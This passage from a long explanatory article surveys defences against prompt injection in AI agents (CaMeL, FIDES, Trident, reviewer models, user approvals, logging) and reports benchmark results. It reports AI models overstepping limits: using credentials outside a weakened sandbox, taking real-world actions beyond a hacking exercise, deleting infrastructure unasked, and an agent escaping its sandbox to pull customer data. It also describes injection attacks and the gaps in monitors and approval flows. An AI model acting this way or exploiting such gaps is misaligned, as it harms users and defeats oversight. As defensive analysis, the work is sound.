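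Willison himself called the pattern "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planner undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the reader's summary to try to persuade the person who sees it. Willison allowed one exception to the separation, which later designs have built on. If the reader must choose its answer from a fixed list of categories, the software can check the answer and pass it to the planner, since a category from the list can't contain an attacker's instructions.

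### CaMeL writes the plan before it reads the email

Google DeepMind's answer to the false address is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. The planner turns Dana's request into a short program before any part of the system reads the email. In plain words, the program might be:

```
email   = get the customer's latest email
address = ask the reader to find the developer's address in email
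send the debug log to address
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the real program, which is written in a restricted form of Python. No step in the program forwards complaints, and the email arrives too late to add one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) says this guarantee holds only if the reader controls no part of the program's flow. If the program had a line such as "if the reader finds the matter urgent, send all the logs", the email could trigger it.

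To deal with the false address, the interpreter tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these tags, the "capabilities" in the name, record where a value came from and who may read it. The address came from the email, so its tag marks it as coming from an untrusted source. A policy can then limit the agent to sending mail to trusted recipients. Before sending the log, the interpreter checks the tag, finds that the address is untrusted, and either stops or asks Dana.

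However, the developer's real address would come from the same email and carry the same tag, so CaMeL can't tell the two apart. Dana would get a request either way and would have to know which address is right. If the address already appears in the customer's account, a policy can allow it without her approval. Someone has to write and maintain these policies, which is one reason CaMeL's developers describe prompt injection as "not fully solved".

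The design can also protect privacy. Willison notes that the reader's task is easier than the planner's, so the reader could be a smaller model running on the company's own computers. The provider of the planning model would then never receive the customer's email.

### FIDES labels data by trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything made from that data. FIDES uses an integrity label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

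The rules for combining labels are cautious. If the agent makes a new text z out of two others, x and y, then z is untrusted if either of them is. Only people who may read both sources may read the result:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One, from Priya, includes a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco}, which is only Alex, so the agent needs approval to send Marco its reply. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, he would be a permitted reader of both emails, and the agent could send the reply without approval. The rule about readers that would have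 stopped the GitLost comment works on the same principle.

FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, instead of writing a whole program in advance. FIDES hides only the data that would lower the planner's trust level. When build-fixer fetches the customer's email, FIDES puts the untrusted body in a variable and leaves any trusted fields visible. The planner has a separate model extract the developer's address into another variable, then proposes sending the log there. A policy can require that the decision to send and the recipient both come from trusted data, while allowing untrusted text in the message itself. This policy would block the attacker's address for the same reason as CaMeL, but it would also block the developer's real address.

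FIDES can also handle some requests that depend on what the email says. Suppose Dana asks build-fixer to send the log to the address in the customer's account, but only if the customer has asked for the log. The planner has the reader check the email and return a yes or no, then inspects the answer. The attacker can turn a "no" into a "yes", but at most the right customer gets a log they didn't ask for. FIDES records how much information each kind of answer can carry, so a policy can allow a yes or no where it would block free text.

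FIDES needs to enforce policies as well as hide untrusted text. In tests by Costa and colleagues, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. When FIDES hid untrusted text but enforced no policies, 21 still succeeded, because the planner could choose to open a variable and read the text inside. No attacks succeeded when FIDES also enforced its policies.

FIDES controls where data goes, but not what an observer can work out from the agent's choices. If build-fixer contacts the legal team only when a customer's email mentions a lawsuit, anyone who can see that a message was sent learns something about that email. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because a stricter one would forbid most useful actions once an agent had read anything confidential.

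### Label creep

Some requests can't be reduced to a yes or no. If Dana asks build-fixer to work through the morning's tickets, the planner may need to read the first ticket in full. FIDES allows this, but everything the planner then decides depends partly on a stranger's text, so the system has to mark those decisions as untrusted too. If the planner looks up an order and then tries to send a reply, the reply inherits the labels of every earlier step, and the policy blocks it. Secrecy labels cause the same problem. After the agent has read tickets from two customers, only staff may read what it writes, so it can't reply to either customer.

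This is label creep. An ordinary program may check whether an order is late and respond, but it then moves on to code that runs either way, so the condition's effect ends. An agent that replans after each reading never reaches such a point, because every new decision takes in the whole conversation so far. *The LLMbda Calculus* reaches the same conclusion about an ordinary tool-calling agent, for which a label check on sending email would always fail. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the company's version of FIDES. Once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless someone explicitly removes it.

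In tests by Costa and colleagues using GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 93.3% of tasks in a simulated Slack workspace and 98.8% in a simulated bank. Adding labels and policies without hiding any text lowered those figures to 20.0% and 37.5%. FIDES, which hides untrusted text until the planner requests it, raised them to 47.6% and 52.5%.

A person can also reset the label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring an action that only trusted data may trigger. An agent that reads the email needs ten approvals. Prudentia can instead ask the user to vouch for the email once and then carry out all ten tasks, but the user has to be right about the whole email, including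 any line that an attacker has hidden in it.

### Trident's three models and one monitor

*Trident* (November 2026) offers a different way to avoid label creep. Its system counts how much information the planner has received from untrusted text and stops when the total reaches a limit, instead of labelling every decision that follows from that text.

| Component | What it receives | What it may do |
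|---|---|---|
| Planner, a language model | The user's request, tool definitions, short answers, and "OK" or "FAIL" | Propose tool calls and ask questions about the data |
| Data reader, a language model | Raw emails, files and web pages | Fill in answer forms, with no tools |
| Policy writer, a language model | The request, the administrator's rules and tool definitions | Write the rules for this task |
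| Monitor, ordinary software | Everything | Check every output, run or refuse calls, and count what the planner learns |

In the paper's example, Jane, the user's manager, has forwarded an email from a caterer with an invoice and a few other requests. The user asks an office agent to do whatever the email asks, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. CaMeL can't complete this task, because nobody can write the plan before reading the email.

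Trident handles the invoice in these steps:

1. The policy writer sets a ceiling for the task, which allows one payment to a vendor on file and messages to Jane and one vendor contact. It also selects a template that the administrator wrote earlier. The template permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account, provided that the account comes from the company's vendor records. The monitor checks that all of this stays within the root policy, the administrator's fixed limits for every task.
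2. The planner fetches the email and receives a sealed handle, which is a name for text it can't open.
3. The planner sends the data reader a form. It asks whether the email contains an invoice and which of the three vendors on file sent it. The planner sees these two answers. The form also asks for the amount and a draft reply, which come back as sealed handles.
4. The planner looks up the vendor in the company's records, and the monitor enters that vendor's account in the template.
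5. The planner proposes a payment using the account on file and the sealed amount. The monitor opens the handle, checks that the amount is under the cap and makes the payment.

Suppose the email also contains two malicious lines. The first is a notice that the caterer's bank details have changed. The planner may propose paying the new account, but the monitor blocks the payment because the account came from the email and not from the vendor records. The second is a request to send the list of attendees, with their dietary and access needs, to an outside address. No rule allows mail to that address. Rules written before anyone opened the email block both attacks, but the attacker can still get the data reader to return a different vendor on file or an invoice amount of $4,999.

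The policy writer never reads the email or the planner's proposals, so an attacker can't use them to get a rule added. In Progent, by contrast, a model that has read tool results can propose wider rules during the task. In Trident, the user must decide on legitimate actions that the policy writer didn't foresee. If the caterer also charges a small damage fee, the second payment exceeds the task's ceiling but is within the root policy. The monitor shows the user the exact payment, marks which parts came from untrusted text, and applies any approval to that payment only.

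Trident also treats anything that an agent wrote in an earlier task as untrusted, including build-fixer's own project notes.

### Counting what the attacker can choose

The monitor measures, in bits, how much information the planner receives. An answer with n possible values counts as log₂ n bits, whichever value is returned. A yes or no counts as 1 bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as about 1.58. These bits count against an influence budget, β, that the administrator sets in advance. The planner can also get information from whether an action worked. If an attacker's text could have affected the outcome, the "OK" or "FAIL" uses 1 bit of a separate feedback budget, σ. Sealed handles use no bits, because the planner doesn't see what they contain.

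With everything else held constant, all possible versions of the attacker's text together can produce at most

2^(β+σ)

different observable action sequences. A sequence here includes the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that ran, but not the contents of sealed handles. The reasoning is simple. The planner's next step depends only on what it has seen, so the run can branch only when the monitor gives it an answer it has paid for. An answer that costs c bits has at most 2^c possible values, and multiplying these along a run gives the bound.

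If β = 2 and σ = 1, the bound is 2³ = 8 sequences. One form with two yes-or-no questions would use up both budgets, with 2 bits for the answers and 1 for whether the form succeeded. The planner could then see either a failure or a success with one of four pairs of answers, so the attacker could choose among five sequences. Afterwards the planner could take only steps whose outcome doesn't depend on hidden data. It couldn't pay the caterer, for example, because whether the payment succeeds depends on the sealed amount, and there would be no feedback budget left to report the result. With β = 3 and σ = 2, the caterer's form and payment both fit, and *Trident* counts 10 possible sequences against a bound of 32. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the sequence.

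The proof doesn't assume that any model behaves well, but it does have conditions:

- The comparison holds the request, the rules, the models' random choices and the user's approvals fixed, and varies only the attacker's text.
- Every tool call must go through the monitor, and the planner must not pick up hints from elsewhere, such as how long an answer took.
- Each tool must correctly declare what it reads and changes, and every permitted call must finish successfully. Real mail servers sometimes don't.
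- The root policy must stay fixed, and the user must be able to trust the approval screen.

The researchers checked the proof in Lean, the language LeanGuard also uses. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the monitor. They separately verified some important parts of the actual program, but not all of it.

The bound is less reassuring at the sizes real tasks need. On the paper's harder benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even the low ends total 24 bits, which allows almost 17 million sequences. The bit count also doesn't measure how harmful the worst sequence is, since a single bit can select a harmful action if the rules permit it. In the main tests, the researchers set the budgets too high to run out, so they credit their results to the sealed text, the rules and the user's review. The budgets are probably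 most useful for narrow, repetitive jobs, where a team can set them low and treat an overrun as a warning.

### Finished work, successful attacks and approvals

Trident's developers compared it with three other defences on two benchmarks. One is AgentDojo, which was also used in the Progent tests. Costa and colleagues classify only 20 of its 97 tasks as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads, so most of the tasks don't test replanning.

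The developers built the other benchmark, ReplanInject, to fill that gap. It has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them the untrusted content determines part of the plan. The malicious text is in the same content that the agent has to read, so the agent can't score well by ignoring that content. The malicious text may imitate the author's voice, a system notice, an error message or a request for new permissions.

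These results are for attacked runs on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. "Approve all" assumes the user grants every request. "Careful user" assumes the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeding, approve all | Attacks succeeding, careful user | Approvals per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 34.1% | – | – |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | – | – |
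| Progent | 64.0% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 1.27 |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | – | – |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.65 |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.55 |

And on ReplanInject, with the same model:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeding, approve all | Attacks succeeding, careful user | Approvals per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | – | – |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
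| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 11.9% | 2.09 |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | – | – |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 1.19 |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.91 |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stop almost every attack on ReplanInject, but they also stop nearly all the work. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs, its policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the reader failed to extract what the program needed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both systems, since Trident's developers designed the benchmark around the one thing that CaMeL and FIDES don't allow. They also tested a later release of FIDES, which did worse on AgentDojo than FIDES had in Costa and colleagues' own tests with a different model.

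With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, the undefended agent resisted every AgentDojo attack and completed 86.8% of tasks, compared with 82.4% for Trident, so on that benchmark the defence lowered task completion without preventing any attacks. On ReplanInject, attacks still succeeded against the undefended agent 12.9% of the time. FIDES with approvals completed more of those tasks than Trident (75.2% compared with 64.4%), but it asked the user more often, and in 90% of its runs the planner read free text derived from untrusted data. After that, the user's review was the only check on the planner's actions.

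The tests show that separation protects a weak model about as well as a strong one, as the theory predicts. The researchers left out the newest models because their developers have trained them to resist the kinds of attack in these benchmarks, so the tests don't show how much separation would add to a current model. When the researchers attacked Trident with methods designed against it, the best one succeeded 10.0% of the time if the user approved everything. Every successful attack involved a request that showed the user what the attacker wanted.

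Separation works well when the request settles which actions to take and the content only supplies a condition or a detail. With Sonnet 4.5, Trident completed 89.5% of attacked runs on the 27 ReplanInject tasks in which the content didn't decide the list of actions, or in which the request left everything to the content. On the other 18, where the email decides which actions to take and how many, it completed between 22.0% and 41.4%, depending on the model. Many of those failures may be fixable. The researchers read 48 failed runs, and only one had failed because the planner needed text that Trident keeps sealed. In most of the others, a model had made an ordinary mistake, such as choosing the wrong record. Costa and colleagues also found that a better reasoning model helps. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

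Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these undervalue strict defences. Tests usually let the undefended agent act without asking anyone, but real products often ask for approval before each consequential action. Labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary. In their AgentDojo tests, a basic labelling system cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing completed work, and FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia. Separation might therefore reduce interruptions for a team whose agent already asks before every consequential action.

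Trident also adds expense and delay. With GPT-4.1, a ReplanInject run using Trident took 34 seconds on average and cost about 10 cents, compared with just over 1 cent without a defence. A support team may not mind this for a payment, but it adds up over thousands of tickets.

Neither benchmark includes software development, a serious omission for an engineering team. To fix the checkout bug, build-fixer has to work with source code and error logs in detail, and it couldn't get far by asking yes-or-no questions about them. A team could declare its own reviewed code trusted and seal only tickets, outside packages and web pages. That seems workable, but nobody has measured how much engineering work an agent could finish that way.

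### "Do what this email says"

Isolating the planner gives little protection when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. If Dana tells build-fixer to do what the customer's email says, whoever wrote the email decides what the agent does. An attacker's request for a copy of the logs would look the same as a customer's. *Trident* concludes that no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from the attacker's in such cases. On the three ReplanInject tasks of this type, attacks succeeded in 13.9% to 27.8% of runs when the user approved everything. The remedy is a more specific request, such as "Answer the customer's questions about the checkout bug," which gives the policy writer a defined task to write rules for.

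The labels can also be wrong. Microsoft's released version of FIDES treats any unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can let a stranger's text through as trusted. GitHub's MCP server can label everything in private repositories as trusted, which is reasonable for code that colleagues have reviewed but not for a customer's email pasted into a private issue. Secrecy labels can be wrong too, because Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely.

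Text can lose its untrusted label when one agent passes it to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a team of agents in which each one uses CaMeL. A database agent retrieves a poisoned record and passes it to a coordinator, and both correctly treat it as untrusted. The coordinator then includes the text in its instructions to an email agent. That agent's planner trusts its instructions, so it follows the attacker's text and sends out private data. Trident puts all the agents under one monitor with one set of budgets. In a small test of 90 attacked runs, the attacker's text reached the coordinator in 17 runs without Trident. With Trident there was one match, which was only a rewording of dates from the user's request. This works only if every agent is under the same monitor, so it wouldn't cover a request to an outside agent over Slack.

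Even with correct labels, data that the rules permit can be false. A customer can claim that an invoice is for $4,999 when it should be for $400, and a $5,000 payment cap won't stop it. An email can also contain an instruction that makes the reader produce an empty or misleading summary. The planner will still follow its plan and deliver that summary to Dana, who may act on it. Separation protects the choice of actions, but somebody still has to check the facts against a source the attacker can't write to.

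### Use in products

CaMeL and Trident have no documented production use, and the clearest product version of FIDES is experimental. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an opt-in feature. Once enabled, it defaults to hiding untrusted tool results from the main model and sending them to a separate model without tools. Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server and experimental enforcement to GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. That enforcement covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers, so it wouldn't yet protect an agent that also reads Slack and email.

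Chrome partly applies this idea. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model that approves or rejects each action the browsing agent proposes. This model receives only a description of the action and none of the unfiltered web content. The design was partly inspired by the two-model pattern and CaMeL, and Google has since described the model as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. But the agent's planner still reads the web pages, so a malicious page can influence what it proposes, and the protection depends on whether the second model recognises a bad proposal.

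## Relying on the judgement of models and people

Chrome's second model has to judge whether an action fits what the user asked for. Fixed rules are often bad at this because people have to write them before the task begins. OpenAI's invoice agent could renew an unwanted contract without breaking any such rule, and Tether can trace what a command does but can't judge whether an edit is malicious. Someone who knows the customer can often tell whether an emailed request is genuine or from an attacker, and no policy can always make that distinction.

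Models have also become much harder to fool. An agent that reliably ignored planted instructions could read whole tickets and error logs, which is difficult when data is separated. Its owners would also need fewer rules, labels and approvals. To guard against planted instructions, a team can rely on the agent's own model, add a second model to check it, or ask a person.

### Models trained to ignore planted instructions

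Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic often uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one card, Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute and tested models in 19 scenarios. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent handles for its user, and the testers count how often an attack works within a set number of attempts.

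The attack success rates already given for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% on one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive ones, come from this benchmark and date from spring 2026. The rate for Claude Mythos Preview stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, and in September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of this kind. But resistance to injection doesn't make a model safe to deploy. In April, Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview, despite its near-zero rate, because of the damage the model could do if something went wrong.

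Results also depend heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat compared two settings from the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) picked out a coding test from the June card for Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
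| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

Attacks on the same model all failed when it was coding but usually succeeded eventually when it controlled a screen, so an engineering team shouldn't use a coding score to decide whether an agent may click through a webmail page. Opus 4.8 has a worse coding score than the older Opus 4.6, probably because it faced harder attacks and not because it is a weaker model.

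OpenAI's results show a similar gap between attacks from the user and attacks in outside material. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker but did worse when the attacks came through tools and external content. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, notes that the model scored a perfect 1.000 with connectors but 0.910 with function calls, which developers use to attach their own tools.

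*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that October's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on a test of whether the model puts its system instructions above conflicting ones. The 97.13% in the title is for defense against instructions hidden in retrieved material, so it is more relevant to an agent that reads strangers' email. It is also less certain, because it comes from a blog's reading of OpenAI's system card. Neither figure describes OpenAI's newest model, since the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

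### Ten thousand planted messages

Suppose strangers send build-fixer 10,000 messages with planted instructions, and each has a 0.1% chance of fooling it. The expected number of successes is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

This assumes that build-fixer reads every message, that each message is a single attempt, and that the benchmark rate holds for these attackers and tools. A success here means only that the model follows the instruction, and a policy engine or a narrow token may still stop the resulting action.

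The average is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but the likely outcome can differ. If 10,000 independent attacks each have a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. If all the messages are copies of one text, most likely none will work, but there is a small chance that a great many will. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the same prompt worked 24 times out of 25. An attacker can also buy access to the same model, try thousands of wordings in private and send only the best one. The 0.1% rate would then be a poor estimate of that message's chance of working.

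The figure for 100 attempts is more useful for judging the risk from a persistent attacker. If 100 people each send 100 adaptive messages, five or six of those people should succeed at least once. That rate is lower than the 9.5% expected from 100 independent attempts that each have exactly a 0.1% chance of success, so on this benchmark, adapting seems to have given attackers little beyond the extra tries.

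### Overreach without an attacker

A model can resist every planted instruction and still do something nobody asked for. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

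Misuse fell from 39% of scenarios to 3.1% between June and November, which is probably the most encouraging result for people who want to rely on trained judgement. Misuse still occurred in about one scenario in 32, though the weakened sandbox made it easier than it should be in a real deployment.

The model may also behave better because it notices the test. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools for interpreting the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company reports how common this awareness is but gives little idea of how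 it changes behaviour. It could make the model more careful or less, so it is unclear whether to adjust the 3.1% up or down.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as was normal for their cyber tests, and the safeguards that Anthropic gives its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, although no attacker had misled it. The conditions were unusual and the task called for hacking, so the result doesn't predict how often a coding agent would overreach. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard, a limit on the environment that doesn't depend on the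 model behaving better.

Progress here isn't steady either. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 attempts actions that users haven't asked for, though at low absolute rates. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 did this more often than GPT-5.5, that the actions included deleting infrastructure and moving credentials, and that OpenAI attributes the increase to the model's greater persistence. Persistence also helps agents complete long tasks, so training it away would make them less useful.

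### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Its auto mode lets a second model make many of those decisions and approve the safer actions. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. In the Tether tests, it caught 91.6% of attacks but also stopped 9.7% of harmless runs.

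To estimate how many attacks will get past both the agent and the reviewer, we need the reviewer's miss rate on attacks that have already fooled the agent, not on attacks in general. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 planted messages fool build-fixer and the reviewer misses 8.4% of attacks in general. Multiplying gives an expected 0.84 messages that get past both. But those ten have already fooled a well-trained model, and a reviewer built on a similar model may have the same weaknesses, so at worst it misses all ten.

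False alarms matter just as much. Suppose one run in a thousand contains an attack:

| 10,000 runs | Number | Stopped by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack | 10 | about 9 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | about 969 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. If every alarm goes to Dana, she will soon learn that they are usually false.

Early results from Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that a checker's false alarms can fall a long way without a matching loss of security. The model has classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, and Pogorelec reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. However, these classifiers are designed to detect misuse by the user, not planted instructions.

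What the reviewer reads also affects whether an attacker can fool it. If it reads the poisoned ticket, the attacker can use the ticket to target the reviewer as well as the agent. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay that Willison quotes, dismiss separate models with the phrase "Double the attack surface." Cross describes a related problem that OpenAI's testers found in simulated environments, where some planted instructions made agents copy those instructions into their own emails, files and Slack posts. A reviewer that reads only the agent's output may therefore still read the attacker's text.

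Chrome's reviewer avoids most of this because it sees no raw web content, but a reviewer like that has less information to judge by. It can see that build-fixer is trying to send a file to an address, but without access to the ticket, it can't check whether the customer asked for the file.

Another option is to let the reviewer read the agent's written reasoning. Digital Applied reports that in a sabotage test of Fable 5, a monitor that read this reasoning caught all the sabotage, but missed 9.2% of it when the agent stopped writing its reasoning out.

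A second model can also screen text before the agent reads it. Anthropic's products route tool calls through proxies that can inspect what a tool returns. The screening model can be small and fast because it doesn't have to do the agent's work, but it still adds some delay. It can also wrongly flag an engineering team's genuine bug reports about prompt injection, because they contain the kind of text it is meant to detect.

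The agent has to accept the reviewer's decision. Otherwise, it may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to get the same result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes a test of whether the models respect automatic review.

### Approvals that people stop reading

Anthropic's telemetry showed that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic saw approval fatigue within weeks of launch, and says that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. This is plausible, but the 93% figure doesn't prove it, because most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful user should approve them.

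Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. One reads everything. The other rejects 7% more or less at random.

| | Approved | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 930 | 10 | 60 |
| Inattentive developer | 930 | about 1 | about 69 |

Two reviewers could each approve 93% of requests even if one stops every harmful action and the other stops almost none. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which requests were harmful. In a controlled experiment, researchers could mix known harmful requests with ordinary ones, vary how many requests each person sees in a day, and measure how many of the harmful ones they catch.

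The sandbox figure has a similar limitation. An 84% reduction turns 100 prompts into 16, so people are interrupted less often, but it doesn't show that they judge the remaining 16 any better. If they do, the approval rate should fall, because the sandbox has removed mostly routine requests and a larger share of the remaining requests are unusual.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to let it work and step in when it goes wrong. This can be a sensible use of attention, but stepping in can't undo an email the agent has already sent. Anthropic warns that this approach requires someone skilled enough to notice the agent drifting, and that it becomes harder as commands get more complicated or several agents work at once.

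Approvals can weaken even a hard limit such as a sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

### Making an approval informative

An approval is a better safeguard if the person can see exactly what will happen and knows enough to judge it. Anthropic gives the example of a shell command that deletes every file ending in ".tmp". Even a developer who can read that command may not know whether those files matter, so a list of the files would be more useful than the command.

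For Dana, the difference might look like this:

```
VAGUE
Allow build-fixer to use "send email"?

SPECIFIC
Send this message outside the company?
To            lee@customer.example
              NOT the address on the customer's account
Attachment    debug.log, which contains other customers' data
Address from  the text of the support ticket
Approval      covers this message only
```

Dana could easily approve the first request, because answering customers is part of her job. She would have two reasons to refuse the second. Ordinary software can take the recipient, the data and the effect from the tool call, the customer's account and the labels on the file. The agent shouldn't write the request, because a planted instruction could get it to describe the log as harmless. If Dana approves a request, the system must send exactly the message she saw.

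Such requests to Dana also need to be rare. Rules can approve routine requests, such as a plain reply to the customer who opened the ticket, and refuse requests that no employee should allow. Dana then decides only the cases where her knowledge helps. Trident's monitor works roughly this way, and it required less than one approval per run on both benchmarks.

The choice of approver also matters. Dana probably knows which customer she is helping, but she may not know whether a database change will break the billing system. Sending that request to the database's owner is slower but more likely to produce an informed decision. If the owner has no time to look into it, though, they will click "allow" out of habit, just as Dana would have.

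### Judgement with and without hard limits

Most published designs treat judgement as a supplement to other controls. Anthropic, for instance, relies more on the model only where it can't restrict the environment. NeuralTrust sees a similar approach in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, because it reads OpenAI's safety case as now depending on the systems around the model. NeuralTrust adds that those systems run on OpenAI's servers, so a team that builds its own agents has to supply such systems itself.

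Hard limits can fail too. Cowork's egress proxy let files out through an approved domain, and GitLost's comment passed every fixed check on its type and number. In both cases the rules worked as written, and only a person or model that understood the content could have recognised the leak. These failures are a good reason to add judgement but a weaker reason to remove limits, because a token with narrower access would have stopped GitLost even if nobody had recognised the leak.

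The disagreement therefore matters most where only a model's or person's judgement would prevent serious harm. Ten successful prompt injections a year might be acceptable for an agent that can only label issues, since people can correct the labels, but not for an agent that can send out the customer database.

Relying more on models' judgement would require better evidence than current system cards provide. If an attacker fails in all of n independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 200 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 successes in 10,000 messages. To support a rate below one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 failed attempts. Those attempts would also have to come from capable attackers who know the deployment and use its actual tools, because the failure of weak attacks is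 little evidence that strong ones would fail.

To test for overreach, testers would have to show that a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, for instance by running the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal the test. A useful test of a reviewer measures how many attacks it catches after they have fooled the agent, and how much ordinary work it blocks. A useful test of people measures how many planted bad requests they refuse late on a busy afternoon, after weeks of harmless ones.

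## Recording actions, stopping agents and revoking access

A tired reviewer will eventually approve a harmful request, and fixed rules did not stop the leaks from Cowork and GitLost. Designers who emphasise monitoring expect such failures and try to catch them early, while they can still prevent most of the harm. For example, an agent that has emailed out one customer's file may be about to send thousands more.

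Monitoring can catch an intrusion that other controls fail to prevent, as it did at WorkOS, a company that sells software infrastructure to developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), an outside agent first got into an internal sales tool on 25 October and retrieved customer records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries that day, traced them to the tool and closed public access to it. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the access to a security researcher's agent that had escaped its testing environment. The agent's first visit raised no alarm, but a simple count of queries five days later did, after both the researcher's sandbox and WorkOS's own access controls had failed.

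A company's own agent is harder to catch because it has valid credentials and reads customer records every day. Its actions may look suspicious only when the log links each one to the person who requested it, the task and the effect. For example, if Dana asked build-fixer about one customer's payment, it had no reason to read 4,000 rows and email a stranger.

### What a useful record contains

OpenAI publishes a minimum list of things to log. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add the sources of the data behind each action. Together they suggest these fields:

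| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Person, agent and task | Nobody can tell whose request the action served |
| Time and order | An approval may have come after the action |
| Tool, arguments and destination | A reply and a leak both appear as "send email" |
| Sources of the data | Investigators can't trace a leak to the text that caused it |
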